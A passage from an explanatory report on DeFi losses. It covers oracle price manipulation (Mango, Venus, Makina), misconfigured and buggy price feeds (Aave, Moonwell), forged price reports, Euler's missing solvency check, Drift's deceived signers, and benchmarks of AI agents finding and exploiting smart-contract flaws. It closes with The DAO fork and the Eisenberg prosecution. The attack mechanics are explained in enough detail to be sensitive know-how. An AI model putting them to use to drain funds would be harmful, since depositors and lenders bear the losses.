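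Lenders are safe from a profit-seeking attacker if moving the price costs more than the extra credit available at the false price. *SecPLF* (2024) calculates the attacker's profit as the loan minus the cost of the attack, which has to include any collateral the attacker abandons. Suppose a service lends up to 75 percent of the reported value of collateral. If the reported price is double the true one, someone with collateral worth V can borrow 1.5V, abandon the collateral, and gain 0.5V. If moving the price costs $24,264, the attack is profitable only when the collateral is worth more than about $48,500, but that threshold falls to $850 if moving the price costs $425.

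For very large distortions, the available credit grows in proportion to r, but the cost grows only with the square root of r. In this model, the lender therefore has to limit how much money it lends against the collateral, as well as how much collateral people may deposit.

The cost of distorting a price also depends on how much money is in the pool. *Vault as a credit instrument* (2026) credits earlier work by Angeris and Chitra with showing when manipulating time-averaged prices is unprofitable, given the pool's depth. But liquidity providers can withdraw their money at any time. If they take out half the pool, every distortion in the table costs half as much, and a lending limit that was safe before the withdrawal may be too high.

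### Mango Markets, October 2022

Mango Markets was an exchange on Solana where customers could lend, borrow and trade perpetual futures. One of these futures tracked the price of the exchange's own token, MNGO.

On 11 October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg, whom US prosecutors later charged over the trades, used two accounts to trade with himself. He sold more than 480 million perpetual futures on MNGO from one account to the other at about 3.8 cents each. If the price changed, one account would gain what the other lost, so Eisenberg had no overall stake in whether MNGO rose or fell.

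Eisenberg then bought large amounts of MNGO on the exchanges where Mango's oracle got its prices. Few people traded the token, and its price rose more than tenfold in under an hour. Each increase of 10 cents added at least $48 million to the buying account's paper gains. At ten times the starting price, 480 million contracts would have a paper gain of about $164 million.

Mango accepted these unpaid gains as collateral, so Eisenberg could use the buying account to borrow assets that other customers had deposited. He withdrew about $110 million. The selling account now owed far more than it held, but Mango could not make its owner pay.

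*From Means to Medians* (2025) puts the money used in the manipulation at $10 million, a small fraction of the credit it made available. Combining prices from several exchanges did not prevent the manipulation, because the same person was buying on all of them. The oracle correctly reported the prices at which MNGO was trading, but a price at which someone can sell a few thousand tokens is a poor guide to the value of a position in 480 million. This was an economic exploit by the test used earlier, because a flawless implementation of the same rules would have lent the same money.

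### Traders who distorted prices in 2026

False prices led to losses at six more services in 2026, for quite different reasons.

| Month | Service | Price the contracts used | Amount | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Makina | $1.33 per share instead of $1.01 | $4.13 million taken | Trades that distorted other pools |
| February | Moonwell | $1.12 per cbETH instead of about $2,200 | $1.78 million in unpaid debt | Faulty code |
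| March | Aave | 2.85 percent too low for wstETH | $26.6 million in liquidations | A misconfigured price limit |
| March | Venus | About $0.51 per THE, up from $0.26 | $2.15 million in unpaid debt | Heavy buying of a thinly traded token |
| July | Ostium | Invented bitcoin prices | $23.75 million taken | A break-in at the price system |
| December | Hydration | $2 billion per unit of SPY | $2.23 million taken | A forged price report |

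Makina invests its users' deposits in other protocols and issues a token, DUSD, that represents a share of the fund. The price of a share is the fund's reported assets divided by the number of shares. According to CertiK's *Makina Incident Analysis* (2026), the contracts valued one investment using the current balances of pools on the exchange Curve. The exploiter distorted those pools with flash loans of about $280 million, and the fund's reported assets rose from $51.6 million to $67.9 million.

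A separate pool, where people exchanged DUSD for the dollar token USDC, used the share price as a reference, so it now paid too much for DUSD. Liquidity providers had about $5.1 million of USDC in the pool, and the exploiter left with ether worth $4.13 million.

The person who prepared the attack may not have collected the money. AMBCrypto (2026) reports that a monitoring service noticed suspicious activity one block before the exploit, and that an MEV bot at a second address carried it out. AMBCrypto's *Makina recovers majority of funds from exploit* (2026) reports that, two days later, an MEV builder returned about 920 of the 1,023 ether it had received and kept the rest as a reward.

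Venus, a lending service on the BNB Chain blockchain, had much stronger protection. It compared prices from two outside providers and capped collateral in THE, the token of the Thena exchange, at 14.5 million tokens. Venus' *THE Market Incident Post-Mortem* (2026) explains how an attacker got past both safeguards on 15 March.

Over about nine months, the attacker had built up a position equal to 84 percent of the limit, which the rules permitted. The limit applied to ordinary deposits but not to tokens transferred directly to the contract. The attacker used such transfers to raise the recognised collateral to 53.2 million THE. Auditors had identified this gap in 2023 but judged it harmless.

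The attacker was also buying THE with borrowed money. The price from one of Venus's two sources rose from $0.26 to nearly $4, and Venus's check rejected it for about 37 minutes because the sources disagreed. The attacker kept buying on several exchanges until both sources reported a similar, higher price, which the check accepted.

The attacker borrowed $14.9 million against collateral that appeared to be worth $27 million at about $0.51 per token. At the price before the attack, the tokens would have been worth only $13.8 million, even if someone could have sold them all without moving the market. When liquidations began, the price fell to $0.22, and Venus was left with about $2.15 million in unpaid debt.

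Early reports put the size of the exploit at $3.7 million, but BlockSec's *Venus Thena (THE) Incident* (2026) finds that both Venus and the attacker lost money. Venus also found no net gain in the wallets it could trace, but suggested that the attacker may have placed profitable bets on THE elsewhere.

The two cases differ mainly in how much it cost to distort the price. At Makina, the exploiter could reverse the distorting trades within the same transaction. At Venus, the attacker needed months of preparation and millions of dollars, and sold at a loss. This supports using several outside price sources to make manipulation expensive. But Venus still lost money, because making an attack unprofitable inside one protocol does not stop an attacker who miscalculates or has a bet elsewhere.

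Some victims at Venus had not lent to the attacker. People who had borrowed THE suddenly owed more in dollars, as Compound's Dai borrowers had in 2020, and lost collateral to liquidators. One user commenting on the post-mortem reported a six-figure loss.

### Losses that nobody planned

The incidents at Aave and Moonwell involved no manipulation, so they show how much damage a false price can do on its own.

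Aave's error came from a safeguard on the price of wstETH, a token that represents ether deposited to earn rewards. The token's value in ether normally rises by less than 0.1 percent a week, so Aave caps the exchange rate that its price calculation will accept, to stop anyone from borrowing against a sudden artificial jump. Aave calculates the cap from a past exchange rate and its date, allowing for normal growth since then.

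On 10 March 2026, an automated program run by the risk management company Chaos Labs made its first update to this limit. The stored exchange rate was more than a year old. Chaos Labs' *Post-Mortem* explains that updating it required a 6.1 percent increase, but the contract allowed at most 3 percent per update. The program raised the rate by the maximum but changed the date as if the full increase had gone through. The limit therefore allowed for too little past growth and fell below the token's true exchange rate.

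LlamaRisk's *Post-Mortem* (2026) puts the error at about 2.85 percent. This was enough to trigger liquidations because some borrowers had borrowed close to their limits. For example, a borrower might hold wstETH worth 100 ether, owe 93 ether and face liquidation if the debt exceeds 95 percent of the collateral's value. If the oracle values the collateral at 97.15 ether, the most the borrower may owe falls from 95 ether to about 92.3, and anyone can liquidate the loan.

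Liquidators took about 10,938 wstETH from 34 accounts. The Block's *Aave suffers oracle glitch, triggering $26 million in unfair wstETH liquidations* (2026) calls this a combined loss of $26 million. The borrowers' net loss was much smaller, because the liquidators repaid debts in exchange for the collateral and gained only the discount. Chaos Labs reported that 141.5 ether of recovered liquidation income would go to the affected users and that Aave's treasury would cover the rest.

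Chaos Labs accepted responsibility for the update but called the problem a narrow edge case in a system that had worked reliably for about two years. LlamaRisk considers it a predictable failure that a simulation before the update would have caught. LlamaRisk also says that outsiders can see the program's updates on the blockchain but cannot inspect the code that produces them. The public rules were supposed to let users verify everything, but they depended on this private code.

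Moonwell, a lending service, made a much larger error in February 2026, when it valued cbETH, another token that represents deposited ether, at $1.12 instead of about $2,200. The figure looks like the token's exchange rate in ether, which the code apparently failed to multiply by ether's dollar price.

At that price, 1,096 cbETH counted as about $1,230 of collateral. Liquidators could take these tokens, worth $2.44 million, by repaying roughly $1,230 of debt, which left the rest of the borrowers' debts without collateral. A smaller group also put up minimal collateral and borrowed cbETH at the false price (cryptonewz, 2026). Moonwell ended up with $1.78 million in unpaid debt.

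According to Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude*, a Moonwell developer and the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the faulty change together. OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026), a database entry with an AI-generated summary, treats the model as central to the incident. The security auditor who first blamed the model later softened that view. Web3 is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss* reports the auditor's comment that even senior developers could have made the mistake, and also reports criticism of the project.

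Moonwell's record is another reason not to attribute the failure to the AI model alone. Protos counts three oracle failures there in six months, which left more than $7 million in unpaid debt in total. A basic check that cbETH's price was close to ether's would have rejected a price of $1.12, regardless of who wrote the code.

### Forged price reports

At Mango and Venus, people bought the tokens at the prices the contracts used, but Ostium and Hydration received prices that no market had produced.

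Ostium is a perpetual futures exchange where customers trade against a shared vault of USDC, and the liquidity providers who fund the vault pay for traders' gains. On 15 July 2026, an attacker with unauthorised access to Ostium's off-chain systems submitted false bitcoin prices, made artificial trading profits and took 23.75 million USDC from the vault. The Block's *Ostium blames off-chain breach for $24 million exploit* (2026) reports that Ostium found no evidence of a flaw in its contracts. According to QuillAudits' *Ostium $23.75M Price Report Signer Compromise Exploit (Explained)* (2026), the false price reports carried valid signatures, so the contracts accepted them.

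Bitcoin is among the most heavily traded digital assets, so moving its price by buying it would have been very expensive. The break-in avoided that cost. An attacker who can sign price reports can report a large false price change as easily as a small one, so deep markets offer no protection, and comparing the cost of moving a price with the credit an attacker could obtain is no longer a good guide to safety.

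On 3 December 2026, an attacker forged a price update at Hydration, a blockchain for trading and lending (White, *Hydration exploited for $2.23 million*). The update valued one unit of an asset named SPY at $2 billion (Antipov, 2026, *Нарисовал $2 миллиарда — забрал реальные деньги*), and the attacker borrowed against it. Hydration traced the problem to Frontier, software that lets its blockchain run programs written for Ethereum.

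Ostium's loss resembles key theft, and Hydration's was a technical exploit. Both are easier to judge than the trades at Mango, because nobody had agreed to rely on invented prices. Mango's depositors had accepted a rule that valued collateral at market prices, and the dispute is about whether they also accepted the risk that someone would move the market.

### When protection causes harm

Averaging prices over time protects borrowers and lenders against brief distortions, but it also delays the response to a real crash. In the earlier example, a borrower has $15,000 of ether securing a $10,000 loan, and anyone may liquidate the collateral once it is worth less than $12,000. If ether falls steadily by 40 percent over half an hour, the collateral is then worth $9,000, less than the debt, but an average over the past hour still values it at $13,500. No one can liquidate the loan at that point,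 and the lenders' loss grows if the price keeps falling.

*Liquidation Dynamics in DeFi and the Role of Transaction Fees* (2026) applies this criticism to averages, medians and off-chain prices. It proposes using current pool prices and setting trading fees high enough to make manipulation unprofitable, which it describes as a "win-win" because liquidity providers earn more. The difficulty is how high the fee would have to be. In the pool of 100 ether and 200,000 dollar tokens, doubling the price and reversing the trade would cost less than $5,000 even with a fee of 3 percent, ten times the usual rate. A service that lent millions against that price would still be an attractive target, and the fee would give ordinary traders a good reason to go elsewhere.

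Comparing several sources has a similar drawback. Real price changes often start on one exchange and spread to the others, just as the manipulated price of THE did, so a rule that waits until sources agree delays real and artificial changes equally. In the meantime, the lending service may be unable to liquidate failing loans because it has no usable price. The delay gave Venus 37 minutes, but that time only helps if someone uses it to reduce lending before the sources agree.

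Borrowing caps address the problem more directly, because they limit how much someone can borrow against a false price. If Venus's limit on collateral had covered every token, 14.5 million THE at $0.51 would have counted as $7.4 million, about half of what the attacker borrowed. But caps also reduce how much honest owners of small tokens can borrow, even when the tokens' value has really risen, and they must be revised whenever trading in the token declines. Venus concluded that it must base its limits on how much collateral the market could absorb in a liquidation, not on the collateral's nominal value.

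After Aave's error, some users suggested pausing liquidations automatically whenever a reported price drops unusually. Chaos Labs replied that the price limit must sometimes be lower than the live exchange rate to reject a manipulated rate, so a pause could disable the protection when Aave needed it. In a real crash, a pause would also leave lenders with growing losses. The company is instead considering ways to restrict how far a mistaken update can lower the price.

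Moonwell's team limited new damage within minutes by reducing borrowing and deposit caps, but correcting the cause required changing the oracle, which took a vote and a five-day delay. Such delays give users time to notice a hostile proposal, which Beanstalk's voters did not have once the votes were cast, but they also leave known errors in place. A protocol can partly avoid this conflict by letting a small group tighten limits immediately while larger changes still wait, though users must then trust that group not to freeze their market without good reason.

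Hydration limited how quickly assets could leave. EconoTimes' *Hydration Plans to Reopen EVM Deposits and Transfers in Stages* (2026) reports that the protocol repaid the malicious loan with funds the limit had held back. Antipov puts those funds at about $4.91 million, more than twice what the attacker got away with. The same limit would slow honest users leaving during a real crisis, and after the attack Hydration suspended deposits and transfers for everyone while it repaired the software. The lending market for apyUSD, a dollar token that earns interest, stayed closed after most services had returned because the protocol had yet to settle the unpaid debt there.

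## Why public code and audits did not prevent the losses

Auditors noticed the gap in Venus's collateral limit in 2023 but judged it harmless. DeFi services also generally publish their contracts' code, so anyone can look for flaws before depositing money. Audits and public code catch many coding errors, but many losses have other causes, and even a simple coding error can get past several reviews.

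### What an audit or a proof establishes

In an audit, specialists spend a limited time reading a protocol's code and trying to break it, then report any problems to the developers. A formal proof shows mathematically, usually with a computer checking each step, that the code has a stated property for every possible input. Both methods compare the code with a specification, a statement of what the code should do. A correct proof rules out violations that an auditor could overlook, but only for the properties someone thought to write down, and only if its assumptions about the outside world hold.

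For example, a lending service's specification might limit each loan to a fraction c of the collateral's reported value. If a borrower deposits q tokens with a reported price R, the loan L must satisfy

L ≤ c × R × q

A proof can establish that the code never lets a loan L exceed c × R × q, where q is the number of tokens posted as collateral, R is their reported price, and c is the fraction of their reported value that can be borrowed. But the lenders need L to be no more than P × q, where P is the price at which someone could really sell the tokens. The rule guarantees this only while c × R is no greater than P. If c is 0.75, a service with proven code can lend more than the collateral is worth once the reported price is more than a third above P.

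Tectonic, the largest lending service on the Cronos blockchain, lost an estimated $75 million in this way on 30 August 2026, although Cronos's validators later reversed most of the theft. Tectonic lent up to 20 percent of the reported value of its own token, TONIC, so a loan could exceed the collateral's real value only if the reported price was more than five times too high. TRM Labs' *Number of Price-Manipulation Attacks Hits All-Time High* (2026) reports that the attacker raised the price about 100-fold in 20 minutes. At that price, Tectonic would lend up to about 20 times what the tokens had been worth before the attack.

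A reviewer could have criticised the 20 percent limit, but whether it was safe depended on the market. Tectonic had used the limit since February 2022. Trading in TONIC averaged about $3.75 million a week over the token's history, but was only $306,000 in the week before the attack. The token had become much easier to manipulate without any change to the code.

Audits and proofs both have difficulty accounting for other protocols and for people's incentives. A contract that is safe on its own may be unsafe when combined with another. A proof that Beanstalk counted votes correctly would not have shown that someone could borrow enough to control a majority of the votes for a few seconds and use them to empty the protocol.

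### Euler's missing check

Euler, a lending service on Ethereum, lost about $197 million on 13 March 2023 to a technical exploit, the kind of attack that audits are best suited to prevent. Its developers had taken more precautions than most. DL News counts six audits of the first version. Euler Labs (2024) reports that the project also offered up to $1 million to anyone who reported a critical flaw and had $10 million of insurance.

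Euler's contracts had to ensure that a user's collateral still covered their debt after any operation that moved the user's assets. Nothing enforced this rule centrally, so each function needed its own check. Jon Stephens, who runs the auditing company Veridise, writes that the functions for deposits, withdrawals and transfers all had one, but the function that let users donate part of their deposit to the protocol's reserves did not. Someone with $100 of collateral and $95 of debt could give away $20 and leave $15 of the debt uncovered.

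An honest user would have no reason to make their own account insolvent, which may be why the danger was easy to miss. But Euler sold the collateral of insolvent accounts at a discount that grew with the shortfall, up to 20 percent. The attacker deliberately made one account insolvent and used another to buy its collateral at the discount, leaving the lenders with the uncovered debt. Stephens argues that a reviewer could easily have found the missing check, but would have needed to understand the whole protocol to see that someone could profit from it.

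Euler's developers added the donation function while fixing a smaller flaw that an outside researcher reported in 2022 and every earlier auditor had missed. The change took effect in July 2022, so audits completed before then could not have covered it. CryptoPotato reports that Omniscia, one of the auditors, said the function was outside the scope of all its reviews. According to Rekt's *Euler Finance*, another firm, Sherlock, accepted responsibility for missing the flaw in the function when it reviewed the fix. Euler Labs points out that Sherlock also insured the protocol, so it had a strong financial reason to get the review right.

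The number of audits therefore gave a misleading impression of safety. If six firms had each examined the function, with an independent 80 percent chance of finding the flaw, all six would have missed it about once in 16,000 times, compared with one time in five for a single firm.

Stephens recommends checking every upgrade against the whole protocol. Developers can also write a rule such as "every function that changes a balance must check solvency" and have software test it after each change. His company sells tools for this, and the right test is easier to design once the flaw is known. Still, the rule was simple, and Euler already followed it almost everywhere.

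### The loss record for 2025 and 2026

TRM Labs, a company that traces stolen cryptocurrency, recorded 207 hacks in the first half of 2026, its highest count for any six-month period (*H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High*, 2026). Losses totaled $972 million, down from about $2.3 billion in the first half of 2025, when the company recorded only 83 hacks.

That fall in losses is mostly due to one theft, in which the exchange Bybit lost $1.5 billion in February 2025 (Unchained, 2026). Without that theft, losses in the first half of 2025 would have been roughly $800 million, less than in the same period of 2026.

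Contract exploits made up 125 of the 207 hacks in 2026. About 31 others (15 percent) involved compromised keys, credentials or other systems that control assets, and these accounted for 76 percent of the losses, or around $740 million. The median hack cost $219,000, but a few very large thefts raised the average to $4.7 million.

Price manipulation has become more common. TRM Labs attributes about one in eight hacks to it, up from one in 17 in 2022. The firm had recorded 32 cases in 2026 by the time it reported on Tectonic, more than in any previous full year. Price manipulation's share of the stolen money has stayed about the same.

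Zealynx reports that OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, counted 122 incidents and about $905 million in losses for 2025. These figures exclude thefts that did not involve a contract. OWASP's 2026 ranking of contract weaknesses puts poor control over who may use a function first, followed by faulty business logic, oracle manipulation and flash loan attacks. CredShields, which compiled the incident data, described a shift from isolated bugs towards structural weaknesses in an announcement carried by CyberNewswire (2026).

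Some other companies' counts differ. The Block's *Crypto hacks hit record high in H1 2026* (2026) cites QuillAudits' figure of $935.3 million lost in 87 DeFi hacks, while Unchained cites a count of 212 incidents and $1.1 billion from the security company Blockaid. The Block's *Crypto hack losses fall below $1 billion in H1 2026* (2026) attributes 207 incidents and $972 million to Immunefi, which runs reward programmes for people who report flaws. These figures match TRM Labs' exactly, so the two reports probably share data and do not confirm each other.

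The growth in the number of hacks is also uncertain. Blockaid recorded 3.4 times as many incidents in those six months as in all of 2025, which implies about 62 for that year. OWASP counted almost twice that many for 2025, and TRM Labs counted more than 62 in the first half alone. Some of the reported growth may therefore come from more thorough counting. TRM Labs and Blockaid agree that a few large thefts account for most of the money.

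### Drift and the power to change the rules

The two largest losses of early 2026 were at KelpDAO and Drift, an exchange for perpetual futures on Solana. OpenZeppelin, which audits contracts, distinguishes code risk from operational risk and classifies KelpDAO's loss as operational. KelpDAO's contracts acted on false information from outside, which an ordinary code audit does not examine.

The exchange Drift lost about $285 million on 1 April 2026. Any two of the five members of its Security Council could approve changes to its settings. According to TRM Labs' *North Korean Hackers Attack Drift Protocol In $285 Million Heist* (2026), the attacker tricked members into signing transactions that looked routine but gave away control. Days before the theft, Drift had removed the delay between the council's approval of a change and its execution, so nobody had time to notice and stop the attacker's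 changes. The attacker made the exchange accept an almost worthless token as collateral and withdrew other people's assets in about 12 minutes.

Bloomberg's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026) quotes Drift describing the attack as a "rapid takeover" of the council's powers. According to NewsBTC's *$285M Bug Or Human Error?* (2026), Drift said it had found no bug in its contracts and no evidence of stolen seed phrases, the lists of words that can restore a wallet's keys. The attacker gained the rightful keyholders' authority by deceiving them into signing. This was not strictly key theft, but it had much the same effect.

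TRM Labs treats the deception and the missing delay as the critical failures at Drift, and leaves the case out of its ranking of price manipulations. The attacker did create the token used as collateral and trade it back and forth to give it a price of about one dollar, which Drift's oracles accepted. But the exchange would not have taken the token without the stolen authority.

| Loss | Amount | Did the contracts work as designed? | Main failure |
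|---|---|---|---|
| Euler, March 2023 | $197 million | No | One function lacked a solvency check |
| Drift, April 2026 | $285 million | Yes | Signers approved changes they did not understand |
| KelpDAO, April 2026 | $292 million | Yes | A verifier relied on false information |
| Tectonic, August 2026 | $75 million | Yes | One buyer could move the price of collateral |

Drift's depositors could have read all of the contract code and still not known whether the council's members checked what they signed. The depositors had accepted rules that a few people could change, and since late March those people had been able to do so without warning.

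### Open code helps both sides

Publishing code gives attackers an advantage because defenders must find every serious flaw, while an attacker needs only one. If a protocol has 20 serious flaws and its reviewers have an independent 95 percent chance of finding each, they have only a 36 percent chance of finding all 20. Auditors also work to a deadline, whereas an attacker can keep studying the code for as long as the protocol holds money.

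Attackers' methods are public too. When the thief at Euler sent the first transaction, a bot that looked for profitable trades copied it and took about $8.8 million. The bot's owner told Euler that this was an accident, and that the bot had passed the money to the original attacker because the copied program could send money only to addresses already written into it.

Defenders of openness reply that outsiders can also find flaws and report them. The researcher who reported Euler's smaller flaw had found something that six teams of auditors missed. If the code had been secret, users would have had to trust the developers' own checks, and a determined attacker might still have worked out how the program behaved. Rewards encourage outsiders to report flaws, but Euler's maximum reward was only about half a percent of what the attacker took. Such rewards work best with people who would not have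 stolen the money anyway.

Outsiders can also struggle to warn users without helping attackers. In July 2023, attackers exploited a fault in some versions of the software that translates Vyper, a programming language for contracts, into instructions for the blockchain. Contracts with sound source code could therefore still be unsafe. *Vyper hack timeline*, by the security company OtterSec, describes how the company and other researchers searched for vulnerable pools and tried to prepare a rescue. They wanted to keep the affected contracts secret, but so many groups were investigating that rumours spread, and OtterSec published a list of affected versions. By then, attackers had drained at least three pools.

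Some flaws cannot be fixed even after they are found. Abrams (2026), in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*, reports that the foundation has warned users of Tornado Cash, a service that hides where funds came from, to withdraw their money, though Ethereum itself and ordinary wallets are not affected. White explains that nobody can change Tornado Cash's contracts to repair them. The contracts held about $491 million when the foundation issued the warning in December 2026.

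Unchangeable code prevents developers and deceived signers from altering the rules after users deposit money. Euler could change its code, which allowed it to repair one flaw but also to introduce a much worse one.

### How well AI agents find and exploit flaws

AI agents, language models that can use software tools over many steps, could make it easier to search public code for flaws. In February 2026, OpenAI, the investment firm Paradigm and OtterSec released EVMBench, a test of how well agents find, repair and exploit flaws in contracts. It uses 120 flaws from 40 projects that human auditors had examined in public contests. In the published results, the best agent found 45.6 percent of the flaws, and the best score for exploiting a subset of them was 72.2 percent.

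*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) gives two reasons why these scores may be too high. About 36 of the 40 projects dated from before August 2025, so the models' training data might have included the flaws or even the audit reports. Contest submissions may also be easier to exploit than services in use, whose contracts depend on many other contracts. The researchers therefore repeated the tests with more models and added 22 real incidents from after the models' release.

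On those incidents, the best agent found the flaw in 13 of the 20 cases graded for it. Five agents then had up to six hours per incident to try to exploit all 22 on copies of the blockchain as it stood just before the original attack. None of the 110 attempts made a profit. The agents often did not know enough about the other contracts involved or gave up after repeated failures.

*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in June 2026 on a much larger collection of 541 real incidents from 2020 to 2026. On a set of 200 exploit tasks, the leading agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.5, reproduced an average of 43.7 percent of the original attacker's profit per task on a copy of the blockchain.

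| Test | When | Best score for finding flaws | Best score for exploiting flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVMBench, published results | February 2026 | 45.6% | 72.2% |
| EVMBench, repeated by Peng and colleagues | February to March 2026 | 47.5% | 61.1% |
| 22 later incidents, Peng and colleagues | February to March 2026 | 65.0% | 0% |
| CyberChainBench | June 2026 | 37.5% | 43.7% |

The tests differed too much for the gap between 0 and 43.7 percent to measure three months of progress. Huang and colleagues told agents which function contained the flaw and what type it was, and gave credit for partial success, whereas Peng and colleagues gave no such help and required a profit. Many of the older incidents in CyberChainBench may also have been in the models' training data.

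Peng and colleagues cite an EVMBench experiment in which an agent's exploit score rose from 65.2 to 95.7 percent when it received information about the flaw. EVMBench concludes that finding flaws is the main obstacle for agents. In the 22 later incidents, however, agents often identified a flaw but could not profit from it, which suggests that the conclusion holds mostly for simpler contracts.

AI agents share some of the weaknesses of human auditors. All or nearly all the agents found the flaw in six of the 22 incidents, usually a clear error within one function, but every agent missed it in four others. The hardest flaws to find typically depended on interactions between several contracts or on assumptions about whom a protocol could trust.

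Peng and colleagues conclude that agents should do a first pass before human auditors take over. Zhou works for BlockSec, which sells security services, so the company benefits if clients continue to pay for human judgement. But their caution is still reasonable, because the tests do not penalise false alarms, so an agent's score does not reflect how much time a developer would spend investigating them.

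An Anthropic study from December 2025 introduced a similar test, SCONE-bench. According to Huang and colleagues, it measures how well agents exploit contracts on copies of real blockchains but not whether they can help defenders find and repair flaws. The makers of all the models in the table have since released better ones, so the scores probably understate what agents can do now.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

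Cheap searches favour attackers when the contracts are already in use, because an attacker can ignore thousands of failures while one missed flaw can ruin a defender. The leading agent in CyberChainBench cost an average of $2.39 per exploit task, and the median attacker in the benchmark's historical incidents made $49,000. At those figures, an attacker would recover the cost of the agent with one success in about 20,000 attempts. The real cost would be higher, because the agents in the test started with information about where to look.

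Repairing contracts is harder still. The same agent's patches stopped the original attack in 47.9 percent of cases, but stopped it without breaking legitimate transactions in only 23.4 percent. Huang and colleagues could test repairs on only 94 of the 541 contracts, because just 153 let developers replace their code and some of those lacked the source code or past transactions needed for the test.

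Defenders have the advantage before launch. They can run the same agents on code nobody else has seen, tell them what each function should do, and fix any flaw before it puts money at risk. They can also repeat the search whenever they change the code, which might have caught Euler's missing check. These searches are useful even if agents find only half the flaws, as long as developers do not treat a clean result as proof of safety. Developers increasingly need such checks for code that AI models help to write, as they did at Moonwell.

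AI may already be helping attackers. Bloomberg's *Hackers Armed With AI Stoke Fears for $130 Billion Crypto Sector* (2026) reports TRM Labs' view that the groups behind the Drift and KelpDAO thefts appear to have used AI to choose targets and design their attacks. The number of hacks reached a record in early 2026. TRM Labs attributes the growth to the increasing number of protocols and tokens that attackers can target, though it would also fit wider use of AI.

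For now, AI agents probably help attackers more than defenders when old contracts hold money and nobody can change them quickly, but help careful developers more when they write new contracts. Better contract scanning would do little to prevent the thefts that cause most of the losses. At Drift and KelpDAO, attackers deceived people and exploited systems outside the contracts, so they would have taken the money even if an agent had approved every line of code.

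## After the loss: court rulings, reversals and negotiated returns

Nobody argues that Drift's depositors agreed to lose their money to someone who had deceived the exchange's council. Consent is harder to judge when the person who took the money used only functions that the contracts offered to everyone. That person can claim that the other users accepted the result when they accepted the code, while the users can reply that they never agreed to have it used against them in that way. Ethereum's community first had to choose between these positions in 2016.

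### The DAO and the split of Ethereum

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum. People bought its tokens with ether and could then vote on which projects to finance. Within weeks it raised about 12 million ether, then worth around $150 million. Token holders who disagreed with the majority could take their share of the ether into a new fund, called a child DAO.

This exit function paid out before recording the payment. On 17 June 2016, an attacker exploited this to withdraw the same share many times, moving about 3.6 million ether, worth more than $50 million, into a child DAO. Under the code, a new child DAO could not pay anything out for several weeks, so the attacker controlled the ether but could not yet spend it.

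A day later, an open letter signed "The Attacker" appeared online. The writer claimed to have studied the code, found a feature that rewarded splitting with extra ether, and used it lawfully. The writer also threatened legal action against anyone who took the ether back. The letter's digital signature was invalid, so the attacker may not have written it. But the claim of lawful use had a basis in The DAO's own terms, under which the code set out the agreement and no other document could add obligations to it.

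Ethereum's developers first planned to freeze the ether, but dropped the idea after researchers found that it would let attackers clog the network. They then released a version of Ethereum's software that, at block 1,920,000, would move the ether held by The DAO and its child funds to a contract from which token holders could reclaim their money. Most miners adopted this version, and the transfer took place on 20 July 2016 without changing any other payments.

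A minority kept running the old software. Their network became Ethereum Classic, where the attacker's withdrawal still stands. Everyone who held ether before the split then had coins on both networks.

### Whose consent decided the outcome

A contract runs only on computers whose owners choose what software to install. When enough of them installed the exception, they overrode the code that the open letter treated as final and the terms that The DAO's investors had accepted. Supporters of the reversal could say that it was voluntary too, since nobody had to install the exception.

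That consent was limited. An online vote before the change, weighted by ether held, was 87 percent in favour, but only about 5.5 percent of all ether was used to vote, and a quarter of the yes votes came from one address. Holders who objected could stay on Ethereum Classic, but most developers and businesses had left, and its coin traded at a small fraction of ether's price.

The decision did not establish a general rule, either. In November 2017, a user accidentally disabled a shared contract on which many wallets made by the company Parity depended, locking up more than 500,000 ether. Returning it would have taken nothing from anyone else. Yet in a vote the following April, the holders of most of the participating ether opposed the repair, and the locked ether has not been recovered. The owners of the Parity wallets arguably had a stronger claim than The DAO's investors, but they had fewer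 allies. The DAO had held almost 15 percent of all ether, so its failure threatened many more people, including some of Ethereum's developers.

The people who run the network therefore also affect whether someone can rely on a contract. They rarely intervene, and the contract's code doesn't show when they will.

### The argument that code is the whole agreement

"Code is law" can mean that courts should enforce what the parties agreed to. That is more defensible than the claim, which some people use the phrase to make, that courts have no authority over blockchains. On an open protocol, the code is the best evidence of the agreement because it is the same for everyone, anyone can read it in advance, and people who dislike it can keep their money elsewhere. If a court adds an unwritten duty, it changes the deal for one side after the fact and makes everyone else less certain about what they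 may do.

Coin Center (2025), a nonprofit that defends open blockchains, based two legal arguments on this view in a brief for the Peraire-Bueno case. The first is fair notice, the principle that people must be able to know in advance what the criminal law forbids. The second is *damnum absque injuria*, or harm without legal injury. For example, a new restaurant may put the one next door out of business without owing it anything, because competition is lawful. Traders on a blockchain likewise cost each other money all the time, so a loss alone does not show that anyone did wrong.

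Another concern is that someone has to decide what users "really" expected, which gives them the kind of discretion that open protocols were meant to remove. The different treatment of The DAO and the Parity wallets suggests that this concern is justified.

### Why fraud and manipulation law may still apply

The opposing view is that accepting a mechanism does not mean accepting every use of it. A vending machine that takes a metal disc as a coin has worked as built, but its owner has not agreed to give the drink away. What the other parties agreed to depends on what they had reason to expect as well as on what the code allows, and courts already consider such expectations when they interpret written contracts.

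Prosecutors in the Mango case made a similar argument. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* quotes their comparison of the exchange's algorithm to the programs that banks use to approve loans, where a computer's approval does not make a false application lawful.

Some laws also protect people who never joined the agreement. Rules against market manipulation protect everyone who trades at the affected price, so two parties cannot waive them in a private deal, whether it is written in English or in code. A court can accept this argument without guessing what a protocol's users expected, and it mattered in the first of two US prosecutions.

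### The Eisenberg case

Avraham Eisenberg raised the price of the MNGO token, borrowed about $110 million from Mango Markets against his paper gains, and publicly called this a legal trading strategy. In April 2024, a New York jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud (using electronic communications in a scheme to obtain money by deception). Blockworks' *Mango Markets crypto trader seeks acquittal or new trial* quotes the prosecutors' summary, "The more he pumped, the more he could steal". His lawyers replied that Mango Markets had allowed the trades.

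On 23 May 2025, Judge Arun Subramanian threw out all three convictions on two separate grounds.

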